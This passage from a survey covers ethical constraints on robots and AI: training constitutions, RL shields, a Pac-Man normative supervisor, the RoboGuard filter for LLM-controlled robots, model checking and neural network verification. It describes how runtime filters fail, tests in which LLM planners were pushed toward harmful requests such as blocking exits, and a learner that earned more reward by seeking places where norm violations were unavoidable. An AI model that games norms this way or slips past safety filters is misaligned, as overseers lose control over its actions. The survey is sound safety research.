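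The written rules in this hybrid don't constrain it the way Asimov's laws constrain Bremner and colleagues' robot. The verdict from "do not kill" enters the graph alongside Delphi's verdicts, and the solver may discard it if enough of the others conflict with it. The rule also applies only if the learned part infers that the sentence describes a killing. One could prove that the solver finds the most consistent set of verdicts, but a proof that genocide always gets a negative verdict would also have to cover the language models.

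### Rules in a training document

Companies that sell chatbots have gone back to writing principles down, though in ordinary English and at great length. In what it calls a constitution, Anthropic mostly asks its Claude models to use good judgement, arguing that rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. It also sets a few absolute prohibitions, such as on helping to make weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, sets out how its models should behave and whose instructions take priority when instructions conflict.

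A document like this usually works through training, although it may look like the constraint-based approach applied to a capable system. In one common method, a model writes two answers to a question, and a model (often the same one) judges which answer better fits a written principle. Repeating this many thousands of times produces a set of preferences, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. The finished model can then answer a customer without any part of the software looking up the principle or comparing the answer with it.

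A simple way to distinguish constraining a machine from training it is to ask what would happen if somebody deleted the rule from the finished system. If a programmer deletes "if he has fallen, call a nurse" from the companion robot with four instructions, the robot immediately stops calling nurses. If Anthropic deleted a prohibition from its constitution, the models it has already trained would behave as before, because the rule affected them only during training. Adding a prohibition likewise changes nothing until somebody retrains the model. Retraining then makes the forbidden behaviour less likely, but only testing can show by how much.

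This also applies to absolute prohibitions, where "absolute" describes what the company wants. Dennis and colleagues' consequence engine always puts human safety before robot safety because the program compares the scores in that order, but no such comparison enforces a prohibition in a training document.

A constitution is still useful because it states the principles that the model was trained to follow, so a tester can look for answers that break one of them, and a critic can argue that a principle is wrong. Delphi's designers mostly tested whether its answers matched other people's, and when they wanted to check it against stated principles, they borrowed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In this respect, a constitution is closer to the property in a verification than to the program, although most of it is too loosely worded for a model checker, since instructions like "Use good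 judgement" can't be translated into temporal logic.

### When the model controls a robot

Language models can also plan for robots. Given a household robot's camera images and its owner's request, a model returns a plan such as "pick up the cup, carry it to the sink", which other software turns into movements. This suits assistive robots, whose users make requests in ordinary language and rarely in the form a programmer expected.

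Google DeepMind has written "robot constitutions" for such systems. One of them starts from Asimov's laws and adds a ban on tasks that involve people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. The rules go into the model's instructions, along with the request and the description of the room. Deleting a rule could change the robot's behaviour immediately, so these rules are closer to explicit constraints than the ones in a training document. But the model is still a trained network that produces the most likely continuation of a text, and it may fail to apply the rule about sharp objects when someone asks for "the thing I cut bread with". The rules would be constraints in the full sense only if a separate program checked each action against them before the robot moved.

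Google DeepMind also developed ASIMOV, a benchmark of how well models recognise dangerous situations and instructions, with some questions based on hospital reports of injuries. Such tests are necessary because nobody could write a rule for every way a person might be injured, even in a kitchen. The strength of their evidence depends on the number of tests and how closely they resemble real life. If a robot passes all of 3,000 independent tests, one can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 situations of the same kind. A robot that makes fifty such decisions a day could meet that standard and still make a dangerous mistake about every three weeks.

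## Learned controllers whose actions must pass an explicit filter

Testing a language model thousands of times gives, at best, an estimate of how often it makes mistakes. For some rules, engineers can get a stronger result by adding a runtime filter, a separate program that checks each proposed action against explicit constraints before the robot carries it out. The filter permits, blocks or replaces the action. Arkin's governor filters actions proposed by a conventional planner. In the hybrid designs below, an unverified learned component proposes the actions.

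### Working out which actions are safe

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose the actions that earn the most reward. It may act dangerously while it learns, and nothing guarantees that it will stop afterwards. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed a "shield" in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). Software computes the shield in advance from a safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. Engineers can put the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces only unsafe actions. The second arrangement also works with a program that has already finished training.

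An action can be unsafe without immediately breaking a rule. A car heading for a cliff, for example, has to brake well before the edge. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) defines a state as safe if there is some way of acting from then on that follows the rule, whatever the environment does. An action is safe if it always leads to another safe state.

Alshiekh and colleagues' example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The learner is trying to save energy, and the rule has two parts:

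- The water level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres.
- Whenever the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds.

An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, and people draw off between 0 and 1. Opening the valve commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres. If the tank holds 94 litres, opening the valve could bring the level to 100, so it is unsafe. At 93 litres the level can reach at most 99, so opening is safe. Closing the valve at 3 litres could run the tank dry, but closing it at 4 leaves at least 1 litre.

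| Level in litres | Safe if the valve has been closed for 3 seconds | Safe if the valve has been open for 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | open it | keep it open |
| 2–3 | either | keep it open |
| 4–93 | either | either |
| 94–97 | keep it closed | either |
| 98–99 | keep it closed | close it |

The limits of 93 and 4 come from Alshiekh and colleagues, and the other entries follow from the same arithmetic in whole litres. The software finds these limits by treating the problem as a game that the environment wins if the rule is broken. The game has 602 states, and the controller can avoid a violation when starting from most of them. Where the table has "either", the learner may take either action. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield rules out an action only if some environment that fits the model could then cause a violation.

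The proof of safety starts with the tank in a safe state. Every safe state has at least one safe action, the shield allows only safe actions, and every safe action leads to another safe state, so the tank never leaves the safe states. The proof assumes nothing about the learner, so it holds whether the learner is a neural network with billions of weights or picks actions at random. The shield has to stay on after training, because punishing the learner for each unsafe proposal doesn't guarantee that it will stop making them.

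### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the model of the tank is correct. If a pressure surge raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the shield, so the proof does not cover this case.

The shield also needs accurate information about the facts that the rule mentions. If the gauge were stuck at 50, the table would let the learner keep the valve open until the tank overflowed.

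Finally, there must always be a permitted action. No shield exists for a six-litre tank with the same valve. At 1 litre, keeping the valve closed could empty the tank, and opening it could overfill it by adding 6 litres. Starting from a different level only delays the problem. The software would detect this before anyone installed the tank, whereas a filter that checks rules only while the robot is running may run out of permitted actions without warning.

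*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model automatically from a simulated grid world, so users don't have to write or inspect it. The tool then computes the shield once, before training. This works because the simulator's code determines what can happen. No equivalent code exists for human behaviour, such as whether an elderly man will take the robot's arm.

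### Pac-Man on a vegan diet

A norm about harm or privacy is harder to check than a water level, and it usually has exceptions. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues presented a filter for such norms, based on deontic logic, in *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They tested it on Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander around. Ghosts normally kill Pac-Man, but eating a "power pellet" makes them scared for a while, and eating a scared ghost earns 200 points. The "vegan" version, which comes from earlier work, adds a rule against eating ghosts.

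A program had already learned to play by reinforcement learning. At each step, the supervisor works like this:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether each ghost is scared, and the possible moves.
2. It works out which moves count as eating a ghost. Moving north counts if a scared ghost is close enough to step into the square to the north.
3. A theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from logical rules, determines which moves the norms forbid, and the supervisor removes them.
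4. The learned program picks the move it rates highest from those that are left.

The logic is fast enough for a game, with the prover taking about a thousandth of a second on average. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, report these results from 1,000 games for each set of norms:

| Norms | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
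|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Eat no ghosts | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 89.3% | 1,344 | 0.79, all orange |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid power pellets | 13.9% | 28 | 0 |
| Eat no ghosts, avoid the areas around power pellets | 0% | −175 | 0 |

The basic norm cost Pac-Man almost no wins, and the score fell because ghosts are worth so many points. But Pac-Man still ate about 43 ghosts in 1,000 games. (In the 2021 tests, the same norm had led to "full compliance", but that was over 100 games with a differently trained player.)

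These violations happened when every available move counted as eating a ghost. The supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it lets Pac-Man enter a corridor where ghosts then close in from both ends. A shield with a correct model of the ghosts would have ruled out any earlier move that could lead to such a trap.

Neufeld and colleagues try to prove that Pac-Man can be trapped in only two ways, between two ghosts in a corridor or by one ghost in a dead end. They reason that two ghosts can't block three exits. But by their definition, a ghost blocks any exit whose square it could step into, so a ghost diagonally across from Pac-Man can block two exits if the maze is open there. A second ghost in the remaining exit blocks it and makes standing still a violation too. Whether this can happen depends on whether the maze has a three-exit junction in an area two squares wide.

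An earlier batch of 100 games revealed a mistake about how the game works. If Pac-Man and the blue ghost step onto a power pellet at the same moment, the ghost becomes scared and Pac-Man eats it. The ghost wasn't yet scared when the supervisor checked Pac-Man's move, so no norm forbade that move.

### When every option breaks a norm

If no compliant move exists, the supervisor scores each move by the number of norms it applies minus the number it breaks, and allows only the moves with the highest score. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who held that one should prefer the option that conflicts with the fewest norms. The score gives every norm equal weight. The unmanned aircraft Ethan would commit several minor violations to avoid one grave one, but a plain count favours the single grave violation. Designers can, however, specify in the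 supervisor's logic that one rule overrides another, which can settle a conflict before any counting.

Some norms apply only when someone breaks another norm. Philosophers call these contrary-to-duty obligations. In the standard example, Smith must not murder Jones, but if he does, he must do it gently. Similarly, a care robot might be required never to wake a resident at night but, if it does, to keep its voice down. According to Neufeld and colleagues, the temporal logic used for shields can't properly express an obligation that depends on a violation. A shield also allows only compliant behaviour, so it can't guide a robot that has already broken a norm.

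One test added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, it must do so while standing still. In a recorded situation where Pac-Man was trapped, the supervisor had treated moving west, moving east and stopping as equally bad. With the new norm, it recommended only stopping.

*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) rebuilt the supervisor with a different reasoning program and compared the two versions on 1,000 games. This work suggests that the design doesn't depend on one particular logic.

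Adding an exception to the norm unexpectedly led to more violations. In one version, Pac-Man could eat as many ghosts as it liked once it had eaten one. It broke the norm 55 times in 1,000 games, more than under the plain vegan norm, and ate 97 ghosts. The filter worked as designed, but Neufeld and colleagues think the learner went more often to places where eating a ghost was unavoidable, because it now earned more points from ghosts.

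### Checking a language model's plan

Unlike Pac-Man, which has five actions and a complete map, a household robot controlled by a language model gets open-ended requests in a changing home, so its designers can't write all the constraints beforehand. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (2023) enforced constraints on such robots through temporal logic, but people had to list the constraints by hand. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which writes them automatically for the robot's current surroundings.

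Suppose Mrs Okafor, an invented resident, asks the robot to find her husband's glasses while he is getting dressed in the bedroom.

1. A designer has given RoboGuard a few rules in ordinary English, such as to respect people's privacy, and a list of the robot's commands, such as goto.
2. The robot's sensors and mapping software maintain a map of places and objects. At the moment it includes a kitchen, a hall, a bedroom, a balcony, and a man in the bedroom.
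3. A language model goes through the rules one by one and applies each to the map. It never sees Mrs Okafor's request, so nothing in the request can influence it. For the privacy rule, it might write □¬goto(bedroom), meaning "never go to the bedroom".
4. RoboGuard joins the formulas for all the rules with "and".
5. The robot's planner, also a language model, proposes goto(kitchen) and then goto(bedroom).
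6. An ordinary program steps through the plan and finds that it breaks the formula, so RoboGuard rejects it.

If a plan satisfies the safety formula, the robot carries it out unchanged. If it doesn't, RoboGuard follows the plan as closely as safety allows, according to Ravichandran and colleagues. But the algorithm printed in their paper drops the whole plan, including the harmless trip to the kitchen, and returns only the safety formula.

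RoboGuard was tested in simulation on requests for harmful behaviour, such as blocking an emergency exit, under conditions chosen to make the planner comply. In the main test, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out from 92.3% to 2.3%, or from about 194 to about 5 out of 210. In the hardest condition, the robot carried out 5.2% of unsafe plans with RoboGuard in place. The 92.3% isn't an estimate of how often such a robot misbehaves in everyday use. On a real wheeled robot, RoboGuard stopped all 35 harmful tasks.

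RoboGuard caused no measurable loss of useful work, since the robot completed all its safe tasks with and without it. But there were only ten safe tasks, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true failure rate of about 25%. The safe tasks were also easy to tell from the harmful ones, because they involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas. A fairer test would include requests such as fetching a bread knife, which a cautious reading of "do not harm anyone" might block.

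Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard always produces a safe plan "as determined by the safety specifications", which are formulas written by a trained model. They trace the remaining failures to the writing of these formulas, such as when the model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In a separate test, the share of unsafe plans rose from 4.3% to 12.8% when the model wrote its formulas without first reasoning step by step, and to 25.7% when its output was also made more random. The theorem was true of all these versions, so it can't explain the difference in safety.

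RoboGuard also needs an accurate map. In one trial, someone asked the robot to run into a person who wasn't yet on the map, and RoboGuard wrote a constraint against it only after the robot found the person. That was early enough to prevent a collision, but a privacy constraint would have come too late if the robot had to enter a bedroom to learn that someone was there.

The command goto(balcony) satisfies Mrs Okafor's privacy formula even if the only way to the balcony is through the bedroom. *GARV* (2026) addresses this problem by checking the routes that a command allows, although its guarantee depends on a correct description of how the navigation software picks routes. *EvoPlan* (2026) defines constraints on measurements of the robot and its surroundings and monitors them on a real robot, which is useful when safety depends on speed or distance.

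*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) describes another design, SafeGate, which decides whether to accept a task before the robot plans anything, and then checks each plan against fixed conditions. It is based partly on an international safety standard for personal care robots and was evaluated on 230 tasks chosen by experts. Reviewers can compare the constraints with the published standard, but a person or a system still has to apply the standard to the scene.

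*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review, calls the translation from language into logic a bottleneck, because a planner given the wrong formula will carry out the wrong task. It describes one safeguard, which is to restrict the model to formulas that the checker can read. This prevents garbled formulas but not well-formed ones with the wrong meaning, such as □¬goto(kitchen) when the instruction was to avoid the bedroom.

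### Can a filter make a robot help?

A robot that never moves satisfies □¬goto(bedroom), the rule that it must never go to the bedroom, but it doesn't help Mrs Okafor. The vegan Pac-Man that had to avoid whole areas of the maze never ate a ghost or won a game. Vishwanath and Slavkovik ask in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* whether a constraint can produce ethical behaviour at all. If morality includes helping people as well as not harming them, a filter seems to cover only the avoidance of harm.

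This objection applies to some filters but not to shields. When the water tank holds 1 litre and the valve is closed, the shield allows the learner only to open the valve. A shield could similarly enforce a rule that a robot must call a nurse within four minutes of a fall, by blocking every other action as the deadline approaches. Because it takes later steps into account, it would also stop the robot from going anywhere it couldn't call from in time. But a shield interferes as little as possible, so a learner with no other incentive to help could leave a man on the floor for almost four minutes.

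The deadline is essential because shields enforce only rules whose violation shows up after a finite time. If the rule is that the robot must call "eventually", the robot has not definitely broken it at any point, so the shield never has to intervene. Many kinds of help have no natural deadline, and some, such as keeping a lonely person company, are hard to state as a rule at all. Bremner and colleagues' robot partly avoids the problem because its planner proposes rescues.

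Another answer is to use the norms during training. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) turned the supervisor's verdicts into punishments, so that the learner itself comes to avoid violations. It also tested agents whose moves the supervisor still checked. Later designs do not need the supervisor. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) builds on a 2024 method in which designers use temporal logic to define when each norm is broken, and the learner loses points whenever that happens. The method punishes violations instead of rewarding compliance because a rewarded agent may prolong its task to collect more rewards.

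A version from 2025 calculated how large the punishments must be to put the norms in a strict order of priority, but this could take 256 gigabytes of memory for just two norms. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler instead search for suitable punishments by trial and error and train neural networks with them. Their norms include a positive duty, to eat a ghost before the score reaches 100. With one of their two learning algorithms, the average numbers of violations per game were:

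| Norms used in training | Failures to eat a ghost in time | Ghosts eaten against the vegan norm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 3.64 |
| Eat no ghosts | – | 0.005 |
| Eat a ghost in time | 0.056 | – |
| Both, with the duty to eat more important | 0.036 | 1.03 |

When both norms apply, Pac-Man has to eat one ghost to fulfil its duty, so an average of 1.03 is close to the minimum. The agent learned to do what was required and then stop. But with the other learning algorithm, the agent given both norms missed its duty in 41% of games and won only 18%. A designer could not have told from the formulas which algorithm to trust.

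In the vegan game, there were about 5 violations in 1,000 games with training and about 43 with the supervisor. These results aren't directly comparable because the mazes and learners were different, but training has the advantage that an agent can learn to avoid traps, which a filter that looks one move ahead can't do. However, training doesn't guarantee that the agent will never break the norm when it has a compliant move. Keeping the supervisor on after training would restore that guarantee, as long as the supervisor has the same norms and priorities.

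Strict priorities among norms can also stop a trained agent from helping. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose most important norm is to avoid collisions. Every trip carries some risk of a collision, so the car stays in the garage. They therefore let a large improvement on a less important norm outweigh a slight worsening on a more important one. The car can then leave the garage, but somebody has to decide how much extra collision risk a trip is worth.

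## How far the verification advantage goes

Fisher and colleagues hedged their claim with "in principle" and didn't spell out the argument for it. For the claim to matter to someone who lives with a robot, five things have to be true:

1. The moral part of the system is explicit and separate from the rest.
2. Software can check that part in every case.
3. What holds of the checked model also holds of the running robot.
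4. The property someone proves is the one people morally want.
5. Trained systems can't get a comparable guarantee.

Engineers can largely achieve separation and exhaustive checking by keeping the design small. It is much harder to show that what is proved about the model also holds for the robot, and to choose the right property to verify. Trained systems can also get better guarantees than the 2016 report suggests.

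### How much of the morality is in the moral part

Dennis and Fisher proposed an architecture with this separation built in. An "ethical arbiter" compares the robot's options using facts from several "evidential reasoners", each of which handles one concern, such as safety or privacy. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately from checking whether the facts it receives are accurate. Bremner and colleagues' decision module and RoboGuard's plan checker are similarly separate components.

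Some of the robot's moral decisions happen outside the arbiter. In Vanderelst and Winfield's version, the ordinary controller proposed the options, so, as Dennis and Fisher point out, it was implicitly using ethical considerations. If a controller never proposes fetching a nurse, even a carefully verified arbiter can't choose to fetch one.

Moral decisions can also be hidden in numbers, such as the distance from danger at which Bremner and colleagues' robot counts a person as safe. The robot has a similar threshold for its own safety, and the researchers note that a high one could make it more likely to protect itself. The model checker received only the results of comparing tasks, so the proofs would also have succeeded with a threshold of five centimetres.

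The verification advantage is smaller for the Andersons' eldercare robot because it ranks every action it can take. The moral part then includes most of the robot's decision-making, which leaves more to check.

### How fast the cases multiply

Each extra yes/no fact doubles the number of states. Here is how long a search would take if a computer could check a million states a second:

| Yes/no facts | States | Time to check them all |
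|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | about 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 13 days |
| 60 | about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 36,500 years |

Programs rarely store only yes/no facts. Tripakis (2019), in *State explosion*, gives the example of a program with three variables, each a 32-bit whole number, which has 2⁹⁶ states, more than 10²⁸. A robot that stored the time, the battery voltage and the distance to the patient this way would be far beyond the bottom row of the table. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012) call this the state explosion problem, and much of the research on model checking since the 1980s has gone into avoiding it.

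One solution is to represent a huge set of states with a short formula instead of listing each state. The formula "the battery is low" covers half the states in any row of the table, and a checker can work with it directly. With such methods, engineers have checked systems with 10¹²⁰ reachable states. Another solution is abstraction, which replaces a detailed fact with a cruder one. The companion robot's model records only whether the battery is low, which reduces about four billion possible readings to two. Somebody still has to decide what counts as low, and a robot that goes to charge at 40% will leave its owner alone more often than one that waits until 10%.

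The choice of tool matters as well. In Bremner and colleagues' proofs for three tasks, the checker explored only six or seven states a second. It was slow because it was designed to run Java programs, and they admit that this design didn't benefit them, since they were checking a model of a Python program. A faster checker might well have finished the three-task search that they abandoned after a week.

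### Undecidability

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) extends this result to harm. Suppose a checker could always determine whether running a given program would harm people. For any harmless program P, we could write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, harms someone. The new program is harmful exactly if P stops, so the checker would also determine whether P stops. Turing's proof rules this out, so the harm checker can't exist.

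This is a sound argument about a checker that has to handle every possible program. A robot's designers need to check only the program they choose to write. Any program with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many states, so a search through them will always end, although state explosion may make it too long to be useful. The companion robot with four instructions has only eight states. Designers can also leave out the features that cause the problem. For example, Bremner and colleagues' software accepts only agent rules whose actions contain no loops.

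A checker can also be allowed to return "don't know". A regulator could then refuse every robot that got this result. This would keep some harmless robots off the market, but it wouldn't let through any that violated the property.

Undecidability matters more in practice for a robot that downloads new skills or writes its own code. Each new program has to be checked, and the robot needs something safe to do when a check fails or doesn't finish.

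### From the checked model to the running robot

Suppose the companion robot's instructions are in the right order and a proof shows that it always calls a nurse if the man has fallen. He could still be left on the floor with no nurse coming, because there are at least three kinds of error that the proof doesn't rule out.

**Sensing.** The camera may have missed him because he fell behind the sofa. The robot's model then contains "not fallen", so staying nearby is the correct action under its rules. Designers of ethical robots have mostly assumed that the robot's information is accurate. Dennis and Fisher quote Arkin's group as calling it "a major assumption" that the military robot can tell targets apart accurately. In its case studies, the group gave the governor the information it needed.

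**Prediction.** The robot may have seen him but expected him to get up by himself. Any proof about what happens next depends on a model of how people and objects behave, and a crude model can be badly wrong. Dennis and colleagues compared their five-by-five grid with Winfield's trials on real robots. At least one of the two "people" always stayed out of the hole on the grid, but both fell into it in 42% of the real trials. They attributed the difference mainly to the grid, which let the robot cross the whole floor in one step. The "people" on the grid also moved towards the hole at random, while the robots standing in for people in Winfield's trials moved towards it steadily.

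Collisions are fairly easy to simulate compared with other harms. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can establish risks to someone's free will or what happens to private information within a family.

The installed program may not match the model that was verified. Dennis and colleagues verified a Java rewrite, not the Python program that drove the robots. Bremner and colleagues started from the robot's own code, but Python has no official mathematical definition, so they had to write down their own interpretation of its rules before a checker could use them. If that interpretation was wrong, or the converter had a bug, the proof could hold for the model but not for the robot. For full assurance, they recommend building a checker that works directly on Python.

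Better mathematics can remove translation errors, because a program and a model are both formal objects and one can prove that they match. For sensing errors, engineers have to measure how often the camera is wrong, because no theorem connects the word "fallen" in a program to a man behind a sofa. They can prove some predictions from the laws of physics, such as those about a battery, but they can't prove whether an elderly man will try to stand up.

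Charisi and colleagues concluded in 2017 that fully formal verification is probably unrealistic for complete, complex systems. They still wanted proofs about core parts, to use alongside tests. The proofs about the consequence engine and Asimov's laws are of this kind.

### Which property to prove

People want a robot that always does the right thing, but *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* explains why this is hard to state as a formal property. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. People disagree about what to do, and small changes to the story change their answers. A formula can't require the correct output for a case unless someone can say what that output is.

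The paper argues that verification is still needed even when the people affected have said which values matter most to them and approved the rules. Such approval is often proposed as a way to make a robot that follows the rules "correct by construction", with nothing left to verify. But in the case of the smart home that would not evacuate, the rules looked straightforward, and the researchers who wrote them didn't notice that they would keep people in a burning house. Residents asked to approve those rules would probably have missed it too.

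The researchers are now inclined to treat the electricity the lights use as a side effect of having them on, rather than as part of the means of escape. The principle of double effect would then allow the evacuation. This may well be right, but they started from the answer they wanted and adjusted the description of cause and effect until it followed from the theory. People often do this in ethics, but it means the verdict about the fire was more secure than the principle that was supposed to justify it.

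The paper divides checkable properties into two kinds. The first is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly. The second is that the theory gives the answers people have agreed on for particular scenarios, for example, to evacuate whenever there is a fire.

Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that they built the system correctly and "validation" to mean checking that they built the correct system. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025), which surveys ethical machines with some formal evaluation, describes the model checking of the consequence engine as verification and the Andersons' Ethical Turing Test as a way to validate a machine's behaviour. Checking a scenario by exhaustive search combines the two, because people supply the correct answer and a computer checks every possible case against it.

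Proofs that a machine implements its rules correctly are the easier kind, but they are less informative. The unmanned aircraft's reversed policy would have passed such a proof. Dennis and Fisher note that even the Andersons' fairly simple eldercare case needed a principle with 13 regions, each for a different combination of ethical features. That leaves plenty of room for mistakes, both in programming the rules and in matching them to people's values. Scenario checks can catch rules that don't match those values, but only in scenarios somebody has thought of.

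Dilemmas limit verification less than they seem to, because people who disagree about how to resolve one can still agree on other requirements. When two people are equally close to a hole, nobody knows whom the robot should save, but everyone agrees that it shouldn't run back and forth until both have fallen in. Its choice also shouldn't depend on the order in which a programmer listed the two people. Both requirements are precise enough for a model checker to verify, even though they don't determine whom the robot should save.

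Everyday cases may be harder than trolley problems, because the right action often depends on what somebody knows or wants. Dennis and Fisher give the example of a robot in a smoker's home. People may smoke in their own homes, but society tries to make sure they know the risks, so the robot should perhaps check once that its owner understands the dangers and then not raise the subject again. One can prove that the robot asks only once, but not that the owner has understood, which has to be judged from the conversation.

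The rules may also change after the robot is installed. *Specifying Agent Ethics* suggests that a robot which learns its user's values could store them as explicit rules, recheck itself against a standard set of scenarios after every change, and flag any preference that conflicts with them. These checks would catch a rule that kept people in a burning house, even though the robot had learned it through training.

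### What people can prove about trained systems

Some trained systems can therefore get the same guarantees as hand-written ones, either because training produces a readable rule, as in GenEth, or because a verified shield checks every action. The remaining case is a neural network whose morality is encoded across its weights and whose actions no shield checks.

Researchers can also prove properties of neural networks, usually by calculating upper and lower bounds on each neuron's output. For example, a toy network might have one input, x, and two neurons. The "plus" neuron outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The "minus" neuron outputs −x if x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two outputs. If x can be anything from −1 to 1, the property to prove might be that the total never exceeds 1.5.

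1. Each neuron outputs something between 0 and 1, so the total is at most 2. This is too loose to prove the property.
2. The verifier splits the problem. If x is zero or more, the minus neuron outputs 0, so the total is at most 1.
3. If x is negative, the plus neuron outputs 0, and again the total is at most 1.

The property holds in both halves, so it holds for every x in the range, including infinitely many values that nobody has tried. Each neuron that has to be split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 such neurons could in the worst case require checking 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Verification tools check far fewer, because a good bound often settles many cases at once.

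Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered, one of which withdrew, and that there were 25 sets of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which is sensible because a verifier that sometimes "proves" false things is worse than none.

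One set of problems uses networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 neurons and just five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds). Because the inputs have clear meanings, the properties can have clear meanings too. One property is, roughly, that the network doesn't report that the way is clear when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards this one. This is a real safety rule that applies to a trained network and covers every combination of input values in the stated ranges.

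VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, is at the other end of the scale. The typical property to verify for image classifiers is local robustness, which means the network gives the same answer for a particular photograph even if its pixels change slightly. The set of problems might contain a hundred photographs, and a proof about one doesn't cover the others. Kaulen and colleagues say neural network verification is still an open problem. One team's tool includes a method that works better on large networks, but that method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

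Local robustness guarantees much less than a moral property would. Suppose the companion robot uses a network to detect falls in grey photographs of 100 by 100 pixels. People want the network to report a fall whenever a photograph shows a man on the floor. To state that property formally, someone would have to define which combinations of 10,000 brightness values show a man on the floor. Nobody knows how to write that definition, and the best substitute is another trained network, which would also need verifying. So researchers instead prove that the network's answer for one photograph of a man on the floor stays the same if every pixel gets slightly lighter or darker. If he has pulled a blanket over himself, thousands of pixels change a lot and the proof no longer applies.

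Verification is no easier for text. A verifier can represent a sentence as a list of numbers and check all the lists close to it, but these may leave out a sentence with the same meaning and include one with "not" added. "Harm" also has no definition in pixels or words that a verifier could use.

The constraint-based approach has less of a verification advantage than it might seem, because a robot with explicit rules usually relies on the same kind of network to detect whether the man has fallen. Its rule about calling a nurse can be verified because it takes "fallen" as given. A trained decision-maker with the same three yes/no inputs would be just as easy to check, since one could test all eight combinations. Whether a proof is possible depends more on what the inputs mean and how many there are than on whether a person wrote the rule.

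### How many tests it takes

When a proof isn't possible, engineers can estimate the failure rate from tests. If a robot fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, one needs enough tests to make this chance 5% or less, which works out at

n ≈ 3 / p

Showing that a robot fails less than once in 10,000 times therefore takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. If each test is a ten-minute scene, that's 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. If the robot fails once, reaching the same confidence takes about 47,000 tests. Strictly speaking, a repaired robot is a new system, so its count starts again from zero.

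The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the conditions in which people will use the robot. Running the same ten scenes 3,000 times each is closer to ten tests than to 30,000. A robot tested in tidy flats with healthy young actors may do much worse in a cluttered bungalow with someone who mumbles.

Even well-chosen random tests can miss the fault that matters. The companion robot with its instructions in the wrong order fails when the man has fallen after asking for quiet and the battery is low. Suppose he is on the floor at one moment in 1,000, and the other two conditions each hold a tenth of the time, independently of the fall and of each other. The robot then fails at one moment in 100,000, and 30,000 tests at random moments have a 74% chance of missing the fault. But it fails in one fall in 100, which is the rate the man cares about. If the testers stage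 only falls, 300 tests have about a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Good testing therefore needs someone to decide which situations matter morally, much as verification does.

Charisi and colleagues recommend a middle way, in which software systematically generates test cases to cover as many practical situations as possible. They say testing is less exhaustive than proof but can cover many more scenarios. Testing also exercises the whole robot, including its camera and motors. An exhaustive check of the companion robot takes eight steps and gives certainty about its instructions. The 300 staged falls might also show that the camera can't see behind the sofa.

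### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proof from small decision modules to the most capable AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such a system should come with three things:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
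- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The shield for the hot-water tank is a small example of all three parts. Its world model gives the possible rates of inflow and outflow, its specification says the tank must not overflow or run dry, and the software that solves the game does the verifying. Dalrymple and colleagues want the same for systems whose world models would have to include people, buildings or biology. They would accept a proof that the probability of harm is below some limit. They also expect AI to help write the models and the proofs, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

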